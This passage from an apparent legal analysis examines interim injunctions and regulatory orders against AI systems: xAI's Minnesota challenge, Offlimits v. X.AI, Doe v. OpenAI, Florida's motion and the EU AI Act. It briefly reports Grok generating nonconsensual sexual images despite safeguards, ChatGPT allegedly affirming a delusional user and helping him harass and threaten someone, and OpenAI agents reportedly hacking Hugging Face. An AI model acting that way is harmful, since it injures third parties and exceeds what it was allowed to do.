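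Bray's answer is partly that judges can learn from a preliminary injunction. It is provisional, so a judge can grant one for a month, look at what happens and change it. The parents and the community could switch off the vaccine answers and watch the clinic's bookings, but a community of 20,000 has roughly twenty births a month at ordinary birth rates, so a month's bookings for first doses would reveal only a very large effect. The judge would probably learn more from records of members' questions and interviews with the members who asked them.

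### Which status quo?

A court that wants to preserve the status quo must first decide which date defines it. Suppose the community launched its assistant two years ago and added guidance against vaccination last year. American judges often look for the last uncontested position before the dispute, which would be an assistant that did not discuss vaccines. In 1983 Lord Diplock defined the status quo as the position immediately before the claimant sued or, if the claimant unreasonably delayed asking for the interim order, immediately before it asked. Under that definition, preserving the status quo would let the assistant keep advising against vaccination.

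An order to keep the assistant "as it is" is especially hard to apply because software changes often. The community may revise its guide every few weeks, and a company that supplies the model may update it without asking the community. The order could mean freezing one version, which would block security repairs and might even stop the community from softening its vaccine advice. It could also allow updates to continue, but then what the judge meant to preserve may no longer exist by the autumn. An order that describes the conduct the community must avoid is safer, because it still applies after an update.

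A 2026 dispute over Grok, the AI system made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows that the status quo can be hard to identify. Minnesota had banned "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a realistic picture showing intimate parts of the body. When xAI challenged the law just before it took effect, the judge told both sides to seek an agreement to maintain the status quo while he heard the case at a normal pace. They failed to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), and the ban took effect on 1 August. By the time of the next ruling, Grok already worked differently in the state, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. Either side could by then have said that it was defending the status quo.

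### How delay cost xAI two rulings

In this case the AI's operator, xAI, asked for an injunction against the state. The ban, which the governor signed on 7 May 2026, allows civil penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued on 27 July and two days later asked for a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction. Judge Donovan Frank refused the restraining order on 31 July because xAI's delay of nearly three months suggested that the harm was not immediate.

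On 4 September he refused the preliminary injunction too. Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his reasoning that a company that genuinely feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner. He also found that the balance of harms tipped "steeply in favor of the State", because legislators had passed the law almost unanimously to prevent an injury that xAI did not dispute. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) says he also noted the financial and psychological harm to people shown in such images. He did not decide whether the law was constitutional. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* reports that he called those issues complex and promised to consider them fully. Like the ICJ in Mexico v. Ecuador, he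 could refuse the request without ruling on every part of the test.

A party's delay in seeking an injunction counts against it for two reasons. Delay suggests that the harm is not urgent, since people in real danger tend to hurry. It is also unfair to the court and the other side, who have to deal with a difficult case in days. The second reason was the stronger one in xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification law. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office pointed out that opponents of a ban on prediction markets, due to start on the same day as the nudification law, had brought the last of three lawsuits about a week after the governor signed the ban, so the courts had time to hear full argument. The office also complained that xAI could name no irreparable injury from its months of waiting, but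 that proves little because the nudification law was not in force during those months.

Critics object that losing the freedom to speak is irreparable even when the lawsuit comes late. The US Supreme Court said in Elrod v. Burns (1976) that even a brief loss of freedoms under the First Amendment, which protects speech and religion, is an irreparable injury. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), accused Frank of fixating on the lawsuit's timing and ignoring a badly drafted law. The ban applies even if the person shown consented, and its definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh. The legal commentator Kathryn Tewson pointed out that Grok would therefore break the law if it edited a photograph of her to show her in a bikini, even at her own request.

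Recent precedent supported Frank. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Minnesota, upheld the refusal of an injunction against the state's ban on election deepfakes. One of the challengers, a state legislator, had waited 16 months, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports. The challengers' lawyers said the decision added to "growing confusion" about free speech and injunctions, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Just the News* (2026). In its brief in the xAI case, the state also cites Maixner v. Eidsness (2026), in which the Eighth Circuit overturned an injunction because the trial judge had presumed irreparable harm from a likely violation of free speech rights.

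xAI appealed, and on 2 October the Eighth Circuit suspended enforcement of the nudification law while the appeal continues. The company had disputed the finding of delay, as The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit* reports. But the order is a single sentence without reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. The appeal judges may have thought three months excusable, or that xAI would probably win, or something else. Nobody should now cite Frank's rulings as proof that a three-month delay is fatal, and the appeal order doesn't establish that delay is harmless either.

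The critics' argument would help the parents as much as it helps xAI. If speech claims brought late still concern irreparable harm, so do late claims about infant deaths. The parents also have a better excuse for delay than a company that could read a published statute, because they can't see what the assistant tells members. But the tests are hard for them to meet together, because if they sue in the first month they have no vaccination figures and look unlikely to win, and if they wait a year for the figures, the community will ask why they waited. American judges can excuse a delay that a claimant spent investigating, so the parents should keep a record of when they learned of the advice and what they did next.

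### Banning speech before trial

An order against the vaccine answers would face another obstacle in the United States, where courts are especially reluctant to impose a prior restraint, an official order that forbids speech in advance. The principle goes back to Near v. Minnesota (1931), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges close newspapers they found malicious and scandalous. In 1971, the Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a restraint.

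A speaker who faces punishment afterwards can speak and then defend himself at trial. A preliminary injunction silences him before a court has finally decided whether the law allows that, and he can usually be punished for disobeying it even if a higher court later finds it invalid. The Minnesota ban relies mostly on penalties after the event. The parents would be asking a judge to forbid religious advice in advance because of its content, which is much closer to the newspaper cases. On the 40% evidence, they might satisfy the sliding scale and still lose because the order would restrain speech in advance.

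English law has a milder rule. Under section 12 of the Human Rights Act 1998, a judge may not restrain publication before trial unless the claimant is likely to show that publication should not be allowed. In Cream Holdings v. Banerjee (2004), the House of Lords read "likely" as generally meaning more likely than not, but accepted a lower probability where the consequences of publication would be particularly grave. If a judge treated the assistant's answers as publication, the parents could not rely on Cyanamid's low threshold, but they could argue that the exception for grave consequences applies because of the danger to infants.

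### Is an AI's answer speech?

The rule against prior restraint applies only if the assistant's answers are protected speech, and American courts have not settled whether they are. Minnesota argues that Grok's image generator is a tool, that any speech belongs to its users, and that the law regulates what the tool can do. Its brief cites a 2025 Florida ruling that treated a chatbot application as a product for the purposes of a liability claim. xAI calls the law a ban on speech and on "the tools of visual expression". Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, thinks the Eighth Circuit's review may clarify some of the limits on regulating AI.

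Even a ruling for Minnesota might not carry over to the vaccine case. The state relies on xAI's description of Grok's pictures as images that users create, and argues that the company expresses nothing through them. A religious community, however, does express something when it writes a guide to its teachings and configures an assistant to follow it. Its members also have an interest in hearing that teaching. The parents could answer that no person chose the sentences a worried mother read, and that a model can give advice its operators never wrote or approved. That answer is stronger when the assistant goes beyond the guide than when it repeats the guide's text. A judge would therefore need to see the guide and the conversations before deciding how far the community is speaking through its AI.

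## What have courts done when an AI was said to harm people other than its users?

In the spring of 2026, judges in Amsterdam and San Francisco each restricted an AI before any trial to protect people who were not using it. Neither AI belonged to a community, but these orders are the closest to the parents' claim found in searches up to December 2026, because both judges acted on disputed facts and restrained companies over what users did with an AI.

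### Grok and other people's photographs

The Amsterdam case, Offlimits v. X.AI, concerns Grok, which xAI later also defended in Minnesota. Around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that people on X, his social network, could use Grok to edit pictures posted there. Many used it to undress people in pictures without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Not every sexualised image is illegal, but even a small share of 3 million would be a large number.

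The companies responded in stages, according to Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026). They limited image generation to paying users around 9 January and announced new technical blocks on 14 January. Two days later, The Guardian reported that the AI could still turn photographs of real, clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis. The companies say that stricter safeguards were in place worldwide by 20 January.

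Offlimits is a Dutch non-profit that began in 1995 as a hotline for reporting child sexual abuse material. Its helpline received more than 12,000 requests in 2025, over 9,000 of them about sexual images, according to its *Summons in Summary Proceedings* (2026). On 4 February it wrote to the companies demanding that they stop Grok from making such images, and at first it got no answer. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. On 19 February it asked for an urgent hearing in summary proceedings, a Dutch procedure in which a single judge gives a provisional ruling.

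The companies' lawyers wrote on 6 March that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok could produce intimate images of real people without consent. The two sides met on 9 March. Offlimits said its own tests showed that Grok could, and the lawyers asked for the account, prompts and results so that their clients could investigate. After the meeting, Offlimits ran another test, giving Grok a photograph of a real man and asking for a video of him slowly undressing. Grok made one without checking whether he had agreed. Offlimits sent examples to the companies on 11 March. The judge heard the case the next day and ruled on 26 March, five weeks after the request.

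Offlimits' director, Robbert Hoving, thought the request for its findings was absurd. In Welingelichte Kringen's *Verbod op uitkleedfunctie Grok is baanbrekend, zegt Offlimits*, he says a company should look at the risks before releasing a product, and that the public are not its guinea pigs. He has a point that the company should do the testing, but it can't repair a fault it can't reproduce, so a court that wants the harm to stop quickly has reason to make claimants share what they found.

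### Doubt that counted against the defendants

Both sides told the judge that they wanted to keep these images off Grok and X, and the companies' terms of service already prohibited them. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards worked.

The judge decided that the companies had not sufficiently shown that their safeguards worked, while Offlimits had shown at least reasonable grounds for doubt. This was enough for an order. The doubt counted against the companies, which controlled the system and were better placed than Offlimits to measure how often such images got through.

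The judge had several reasons for doubt. The companies said that Grok could not make child sexual abuse material, but they also said that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance. They described safeguards for Grok's website and for the version inside X, but apparently not for the separate app. They had tried Offlimits' prompts and reported that the version inside X refused them, but the judge thought this insufficient. They had not tested prompts that mention a child's age, because the law forbids it, so they had no test results to support their claim that such prompts never worked.

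The judge also wrote, mistakenly, that Offlimits made its video on the day the companies issued their categorical denial. According to the same judgment, the letter containing the denial was three days older than the video. The mistake makes little difference, because the companies maintained the denial at the hearing.

The defendants had claimed that Grok's safeguards could not fail, so a single video was enough to refute them, although it showed little about how often the safeguards failed. If they had claimed instead that their filters stopped nearly every attempt, the judge would have had to decide how many failures the law allows.

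The judge went further on images of children, with less evidence. Offlimits had generated pictures of a fictional girl who it said looked about 14. One was clearly sexualised but showed no explicit nudity, and the judge left open whether it was illegal. The judge still banned Grok from generating child sexual abuse material, reasoning that users could push the boundaries and that the safeguards remained in doubt. A mistaken ban would have done the companies very little harm, since nobody has a right to make such material.

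The companies also argued that users create the images and that Grok is only their tool. The judge answered that this might affect who is liable, but that a court can still order whoever controls a function to prevent its unlawful use. A Dutch judge could give a similar answer to a community that says its members are responsible for their own choices about vaccines. The comparison is imperfect because the video of the man infringed his privacy as soon as it existed, whereas advice against vaccination harms a baby only if a member follows it and an infection results.

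The judge accepted that Offlimits was acting in the public interest for people whom Grok might depict undressed in future, and did not require it to name any victims or show how many there were. Where courts allow such claims, the parents could use the same route. For example, a children's health charity might sue on behalf of all the infants in the district without having to predict which of them would catch measles.

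### What the order forbids, and where

The order forbids xAI from making or distributing images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent. It also forbids xAI from generating, distributing or offering in the Netherlands anything that counts as child pornography under Dutch law. xAI must tell Offlimits in writing how it has complied.

Of the other two defendants, X Corp. operates the social network outside Europe and an Irish company operates it in Europe. The judge barred both from offering Grok on X while Grok breaches the first ban, and barred the Irish company from doing so while Grok breaches the second. Grok can therefore stay on X if the forbidden function is removed.

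Each of the three companies must pay €100,000 for every day it disobeys the order, up to €10 million each and €30 million in total. The order took effect immediately. The companies also had to pay Offlimits' legal costs, which the judge set at €2,226.57.

The claimant and the court described the order's reach differently. In its announcement, Offlimits (2026) says that because Grok does not check where the people in photographs live, xAI may no longer offer the undressing function anywhere in the world. The court's summary, in Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding* (2026), limits the ban to images of people who live in the Netherlands and to making and distributing images there. Metro's *Rechter verbiedt uitkleedfunctie in chatbot Grok* (2026) reports that the claimants asked for a worldwide ban and the judge did not grant it.

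The announcement misstates what the judge ordered, but it is closer to what xAI would have to do. The first ban protects Dutch residents wherever the user is, so xAI would be in breach if a man in Texas used Grok to undress a woman who lives in Utrecht in a photograph. Grok can't determine from her face where she lives, so unless xAI starts checking for consent or residence, the only safe way to comply is to remove the function for everyone.

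The same could happen in the vaccine case. An order might protect only the babies in the next town, but the assistant can't identify which members will sit near one of them on a bus, so in practice the community would have to stop the advice for all 20,000 people.

The order is also difficult to comply with because it makes no allowance for rare failures. According to Metro, xAI's lawyers had warned that some users will always find a way round safeguards. The judge replied that the companies would owe nothing if they had made such images impossible, as they said they had. That is fair to a party that has made this claim, but it would be much harsher on an operator that had admitted from the start that its model sometimes fails, as a community running a language model might well have to.

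Hoving told Welingelichte Kringen that he was "100 percent" certain the companies would appeal. Searches found no report that they did, or evidence of whether they complied or paid any penalties. The judge set no end date and did not tell Offlimits to start a full case. Unless one of the parties starts one, the provisional ruling could be the only ruling, as the tuna order was for Japan.

### The stalker's account

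In Doe v. OpenAI, a Californian woman suing anonymously says that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT for months while he became increasingly delusional. He believed he had found a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were after him. According to her, the chatbot agreed with him and helped him write dozens of fake psychological reports that described her as disturbed and dangerous. He sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. Later he used ChatGPT to encode a death threat, which he sent to her family.

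She says OpenAI had several warnings. In August 2025 its automated system flagged the man's account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons" and shut it down, but an employee restored it the next day. In November she reported the abuse herself. OpenAI called the report serious and promised to act, but she says it did nothing. Police arrested the man in January 2026 on four felony charges, including communicating a bomb threat. A criminal court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. In April it ordered his release because the state had been slow to transfer him to the facility.

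OpenAI says it suspended the man's account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That timing is hard to reconcile with the notice the plaintiff says she sent in November. She sued on 9 April. The next day her lawyers filed the *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), which asked the court to bar the man from all OpenAI products and to make the company ensure that he had not opened new accounts. She also wanted OpenAI to tell her if he tried to regain access and to preserve his conversations for trial, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*.

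Judge Harold Kahn heard the application on 13 April. He issued a temporary restraining order that kept the man's account suspended until 6 May, when the judge would consider a longer injunction. He also told OpenAI to give her lawyers the man's chat logs by 17 April.

OpenAI had already locked the account when Kahn ordered it suspended, so the order had no immediate effect. But it meant OpenAI could no longer choose to restore access, and the woman's lawyers had stressed that the company had lifted a suspension of the same man once before. In Mexico v. Ecuador, the ICJ treated a promise as a reason not to make an order, whereas Kahn made a voluntary step mandatory. A history of broken or reversed assurances may explain the difference, although Kahn is not reported to have given that reason.

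The chat logs may have mattered more. In Futurism's *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her*, her legal team says the logs could contain information she needed to protect herself, including clues to the man's plans and whereabouts. A similar order would greatly help the parents, since they can't test the community's assistant as Offlimits tested Grok. The community would object that members' conversations with the assistant are close to confession. A judge could partly address that objection by asking only for exchanges about vaccination, with names removed.

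### The Packingham argument

At the hearing, OpenAI relied on Packingham v. North Carolina. In that 2017 case, the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social networks open to minors. The justices thought the law far too broad because it cut people off from news, discussion and job advertisements to prevent one kind of abuse. They left room for narrower laws, such as one against contacting children.

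OpenAI's lawyers argued by analogy that the woman was asking the court to keep a man off ChatGPT entirely, even for looking up ordinary information, and that this went further than the danger required. This account is second-hand and probably incomplete. It comes from notes that a research assistant took for the law professor Eugene Volokh, who published them in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*.

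Packingham helps OpenAI in one respect, because the people in that case kept their right to speak and read online despite criminal convictions, and no court had convicted this man of anything. It is otherwise a poor match. North Carolina's law applied to everyone on its register and covered many of the main places where people talk online, whereas Kahn's order applied to one man and one company's service for 23 days, after specific allegations that he had used that service to threaten someone.

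The man could also have started using a rival chatbot right away. That makes the order a lighter restriction on his speech but also less useful to the woman, unless ChatGPT offered something a rival could not replace, such as his long history with it.

A narrower order might have let him use ChatGPT but blocked it from producing anything about her. This would have addressed OpenAI's concern about his access to information. But she would have had to rely on OpenAI to monitor him, and her complaint is that its monitoring system had flagged him as dangerous and a person had overridden the flag. So the case for a narrow measure depends partly on whether anyone can trust the operator to apply it.

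In the vaccine case, an objection modelled on Packingham would be strong against shutting down the whole assistant but much weaker against an order limited to vaccine answers.

### The person who was not in court

The man had no lawyer at the hearing, and as far as Volokh's assistant could tell, the judge did not discuss his free speech rights. Only OpenAI raised them, and it had locked him out five days earlier.

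Volokh thinks this is a serious problem. The First Amendment doesn't restrict OpenAI's own decision to close a customer's account, but when a judge orders the closure, the state is limiting what the customer can say and read. Courts can restrict the speech of people in jail or under commitment, but Volokh doubts that they can do so through an emergency order in someone else's lawsuit. He also asks whether a judge could cut off a person's Gmail in the same way. He concedes that an emergency order may be justifiable if another court has already found that the person committed a crime and is seriously unwell.

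His concession applies only loosely to this case, because finding a man unfit to stand trial does not establish that he committed the crime. Still, the woman described a direct threat to her life, and a hearing held only after the man found a lawyer might have come too late. Kahn's date of 6 May could have given him a chance to be heard, if anyone told him about it.

Members of the religious community would be in a similar position. The parents would sue the community, not the members who use the assistant, and the community's leaders would speak for those members. The leaders could adequately represent members who agree with them, but would less adequately represent a mother who wants the advice because she is undecided, or one who would be glad if the assistant stopped giving it. A judge could invite members to write in before the order is renewed, which would take almost no effort.

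The reports of the restraining order date from April and do not cover what happened on 6 May. They therefore do not establish whether the woman got a preliminary injunction, or what a judge thought of the Packingham argument after having time to consider it. The case is evidence only of three weeks of restraint.

### Florida's request

Florida made a much larger request on 28 September, when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court for a temporary injunction before trial in his case against OpenAI. He had sued the company on 1 June, after prosecutors reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of the April 2025 shootings at Florida State University, which killed two people and wounded six. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT is not responsible for the crime.

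Florida's attorney general wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing any new AI model without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). He also wants it to keep ChatGPT away from minors in Florida and to ban claims that the product is safe. Several of these requests protect users, but the one about new models is meant to protect everybody. The motion supports that request by citing a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

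According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, Uthmeier argues that a state enforcing a consumer protection law that provides for injunctions needs to show only a substantial likelihood of winning, and does not have to prove irreparable harm separately. If the court agrees, a public official could obtain an interim order where private claimants would fail because they can't prove irreparable harm. The parents might then do better to persuade their attorney general to sue than to bring their own suit. That would not help them with causation, though, because a substantial likelihood of winning is hard to show for a claim with a 40% chance.

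OpenAI answered that it had paused training of its most capable models three days before the motion and would resume only when confident of its safeguards. The court could treat that as a reason to do nothing or, like Kahn, make the pause compulsory. Searches found no ruling. *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, a Hindustan Times report from late October, mentions the request but no decision.

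Eight other attorneys general later sued OpenAI in their own state courts, on 14 October (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*), but those complaints are mainly about children and other vulnerable users. Other interim rulings probably exist but are hard to find, especially refusals, because claimants publicise the orders they win and trial courts turn down many requests with little notice. We therefore can't infer from two successes how often outsiders succeed.

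### How much of this carries over to a community

The Amsterdam and San Francisco judges restrained companies. xAI may lose customers if it has to remove a function from Grok, and OpenAI loses one user if it has to lock an account. Neither company could say that a court was interfering with how a people governs itself or passes on its faith, so neither judge had to weigh that interference.

No company in either case defended what its AI was accused of doing. The companies in Offlimits agreed that the images were wrong and insisted that Grok no longer made them. OpenAI had already suspended the account. Each judge ordered a company to do what it said it was already doing, so there was little burden on the company to weigh against the alleged harm. The Amsterdam judge did not separately balance the harms.

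The community in the vaccine case openly defends its assistant's advice, so an order would take away something it values and intends to keep. The Amsterdam judge's reasonable doubt would not help the parents much, because it concerned whether safeguards prevented an admitted wrong. The parents would first have to show that the advice changes what members do, which is difficult.

Doe is closer on this point because the harm there also depended on a person's decisions. Kahn restrained the operator without first deciding how far ChatGPT had caused the stalking. But his case involved one identified man, a record of threats and an arrest, whereas the parents are relying on a fall in the vaccination rate that a preacher's influence might explain.

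Offlimits would be much more useful to them if the community changed its position and agreed that the assistant should stop advising against the vaccine. Suppose the community promised the court that the assistant now sends every vaccine question to a doctor, and a former member then produced a transcript from last week in which the assistant still advised against the vaccine. The judge would only have to decide whether the advice had stopped.

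## What can regulators order before they reach a final decision?

Parents who go to court need a lawyer, some evidence and a judge willing to act on it. A regulator can open an inquiry on its own initiative and demand records that the parents have no right to see. It may restrict a product within days. But it can act only on the grounds in its statute, and those may have little to do with measles.

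### Article 79 of the EU AI Act

Suppose the community and the parents live in the European Union. The EU AI Act makes market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products are safe and lawful, responsible for dealing with dangerous AI systems. Article 79 sets out the steps they follow.

An authority must evaluate an AI system when it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights (*Article 79*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). These people needn't be users, so the babies count. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A small chance that an infant will die could therefore be enough, as it might be for an English judge.

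The authority then examines whether the system complies with the Act, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups. The article sets no time limit for this examination. If the authority finds a breach, it orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a period of at most 15 working days. If the operator doesn't do enough in that time, the authority must take provisional measures, ranging from a restriction to a recall.

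It must also report the measure and the operator's arguments to the European Commission (the EU's executive) and the other member states. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the system broke one of the Act's bans. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified.

Article 79 doesn't let an authority restrict the assistant on suspicion while it is still investigating. Unlike a judge granting a preliminary injunction, the authority must first find a breach and give the operator time to fix it. Its measure is called "provisional" only because the rest of Europe hasn't yet accepted it.

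Under the EU's general regulation on product checks, the operator still normally has at least ten working days to put its case before an authority issues an order. The authority can hear the operator afterwards if health or safety makes the matter urgent.

### When another country objects

Under Article 81, if another member state objects in time, or the Commission thinks the measure breaks EU law, the Commission consults the authority and the operator. It must decide within six months of the original notification, or within 60 days if the case concerns one of the bans. If it finds the measure justified, every member state must restrict the system; otherwise, the state that imposed the measure must withdraw it.

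The community can't start this review itself. Only a foreign authority or the Commission can, and neither seems likely to take an interest in a group of 20,000 people in one country, so in practice the community would have to challenge the order in its national courts. Article 81 also doesn't suspend the restriction during the review, so the community could spend six months under a measure that the Commission then declares unjustified.

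### A system that obeys the law and is still dangerous

The parents don't claim that the assistant malfunctioned, so they would prefer Article 82, which covers systems that comply with the Act and still present a risk. The authority must first consult the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. It can then require the operator to remove the risk within a set period, and the Commission reviews whether the measure is justified. The consultation could help the community, because someone other than its lawyers might raise freedom of religion.

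But Article 82 applies only to high-risk systems. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, including employment, education and law enforcement, but not religious counsel. It also treats AI that forms part of certain regulated products as high-risk. An assistant intended to give medical advice might count as a medical device, but the community would say its assistant teaches doctrine.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

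The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on a compliance company's website, lists eleven changes, none of them to Articles 79, 81 or 82. Authorities have been able to use all three articles since 2 August 2026.

The amendments postponed many of the duties that authorities would enforce. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include the rules on what counts as high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. So although Article 82 is in force, it probably has no systems to apply to yet.

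Until then, an authority using Article 79 can enforce mainly the Act's bans and transparency rules. From 2 December 2026, two new bans apply to AI that makes intimate images without consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. They would let a regulator deal with a function that digitally undresses people under the shorter timetable. Some countries may not be ready to use these powers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several member states had yet to appoint authorities for certain AI systems.

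The parents' best argument is probably the Act's ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques, because it covers harm to people other than the user. But the ban applies only if the technique leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, which the community disputes. An assistant that openly repeats a published teaching also doesn't look deceptive. The transparency rules require the community to tell members that they are talking to an AI, but it could do this with a one-line notice and keep using the assistant.

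An authority would thus have good reason to investigate the assistant under Article 79, but perhaps no breach to act on. The general regulation on product checks gives authorities a separate power to remove products that present a serious risk, but it is doubtful that this power extends to religious advice given by software.

### Is the community a provider or a deployer?

The Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses a system under its own authority.

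Suppose the community adds its guide to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and offers the result to members under its own name. It would probably be the provider of the assistant, even though another company built the model, because the definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. It would probably be the deployer too. If it only subscribed to a commercial chatbot and pasted in the guide, it would look more like a deployer alone.

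The community could try to rely on two exemptions. The one for personal use covers only individuals acting in a private capacity, so it wouldn't cover the community. The other covers AI systems released under free and open-source licences. To qualify, the community would have to release its own assistant under such a licence, and downloading an open model wouldn't be enough. Even then, the exemption excludes systems that fall under the transparency rules, as a chat assistant normally does.

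Under Article 79, an authority can give orders to the community whether it is a provider or a deployer, because both are "operators". The community's lawyers might do better to argue about which measures are permitted than about which label applies. "Making available on the market" requires a commercial activity, and "recall" concerns systems made available to deployers. Neither term fits well with an assistant that a congregation built for itself and already runs. A court might give this argument little weight, since accepting it would leave the authority almost no power over home-made systems.

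### Data protection: ChatGPT and DeepSeek

European regulators used data protection law to stop AI services well before the AI Act applied. On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault had exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante also said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting vast amounts of personal data to train its models and had told people too little about it. It objected that ChatGPT stated falsehoods about people and that nothing prevented young children from using it.

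The Garante made the order without hearing OpenAI first. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT throughout Italy. In April the Garante listed its terms for lifting the order, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, change its legal basis for doing so, and ask users their age. It also had to let people object to its use of their data, including people who had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after blocking it.

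The Garante finished its investigation in December 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company said it would appeal. Without the interim order, people would have waited another twenty months for the Garante to act. But the Garante made both decisions, so the fine is weak evidence that the interim order was right.

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. On 28 January 2025 it asked what data the company collected and where it stored them. The two companies behind the service replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

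South Korea's regulator reached a milder arrangement with DeepSeek in February. The company suspended new downloads of its app while it corrected its privacy practices, but existing users could keep using it. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after about ten weeks. A company that cooperates may therefore get a narrower restriction than one that denies the regulator's authority, which is a good reason for the community to cooperate from the regulator's first letter.

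Both regulators' measures applied to DeepSeek's own service. They didn't cover people running a copy of its model on their own computers, who would have had to answer for their own handling of data. A community that runs an open-weight model is in that position. Its members' questions reveal their religion and sometimes their health, both of which European law treats as especially sensitive. Article 91 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows some religious bodies with long-standing privacy rules of their own to keep those rules and have a separate supervisor, so the regulator might not be the usual national one.

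The parents could tip off the data protection authority, but this would be a poor way to protect their children. The assistant doesn't process the babies' data, so any suspension would have to rest on how the community handles its members' data. The terms for lifting an order follow from the legal ground for making it, so the community could switch the assistant back on once it had rewritten its privacy notice and secured its records. The order could restrict the whole assistant for a month and still leave the vaccine advice unchanged.

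### The national blocks on Grok

In January 2026, countries blocked Grok because of the harm itself, its images undressing people. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January, Malaysia followed a day later, and the Philippines also blocked it briefly. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI, and found that their replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse after it happened.

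Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after the companies had added safeguards. Indonesia restored it on 1 February, after X had described its measures in a letter, but the government warned that it would block Grok again if the abuse continued. Both governments protected outsiders, as the Amsterdam court did two months later, but they blocked all of Grok, even for people who had never asked it for a picture. The court's order was much narrower but has no end date. A government that expects to lift a block within weeks may worry less about blocking too much.

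### Meta, WhatsApp and harm to a market

The European Commission's order of 9 June 2026 against Meta shows how a regulator argues that harm is irreparable while the facts are still in dispute. Meta owns the messaging service WhatsApp and has its own assistant, Meta AI. In October 2025 it changed its terms to exclude rival general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, from the interface that businesses use to reach people on WhatsApp. The ban took full effect on 15 January 2026. In March Meta let its rivals back in for a fee, which the Commission considered high enough to amount to another ban. In May Meta offered one month of free access, according to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

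Under EU competition law, the European Commission can issue an interim order only if it finds an infringement "at first sight" and there is an urgent need to prevent serious and irreparable harm to competition. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026) says both conditions were met. The Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms. Disobeying could cost Meta up to 10% of its annual turnover.

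The Commission's reasoning on harm depended on timing, because the market for assistants was still young enough for small companies to challenge large ones. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible, argued in her *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the market might have "tipped" towards Meta before the investigation ended. A fine several years later couldn't bring back companies that had already left. Mondaq (2026) adds that the Commission's only earlier order under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, established that even gradual harm can justify interim measures.

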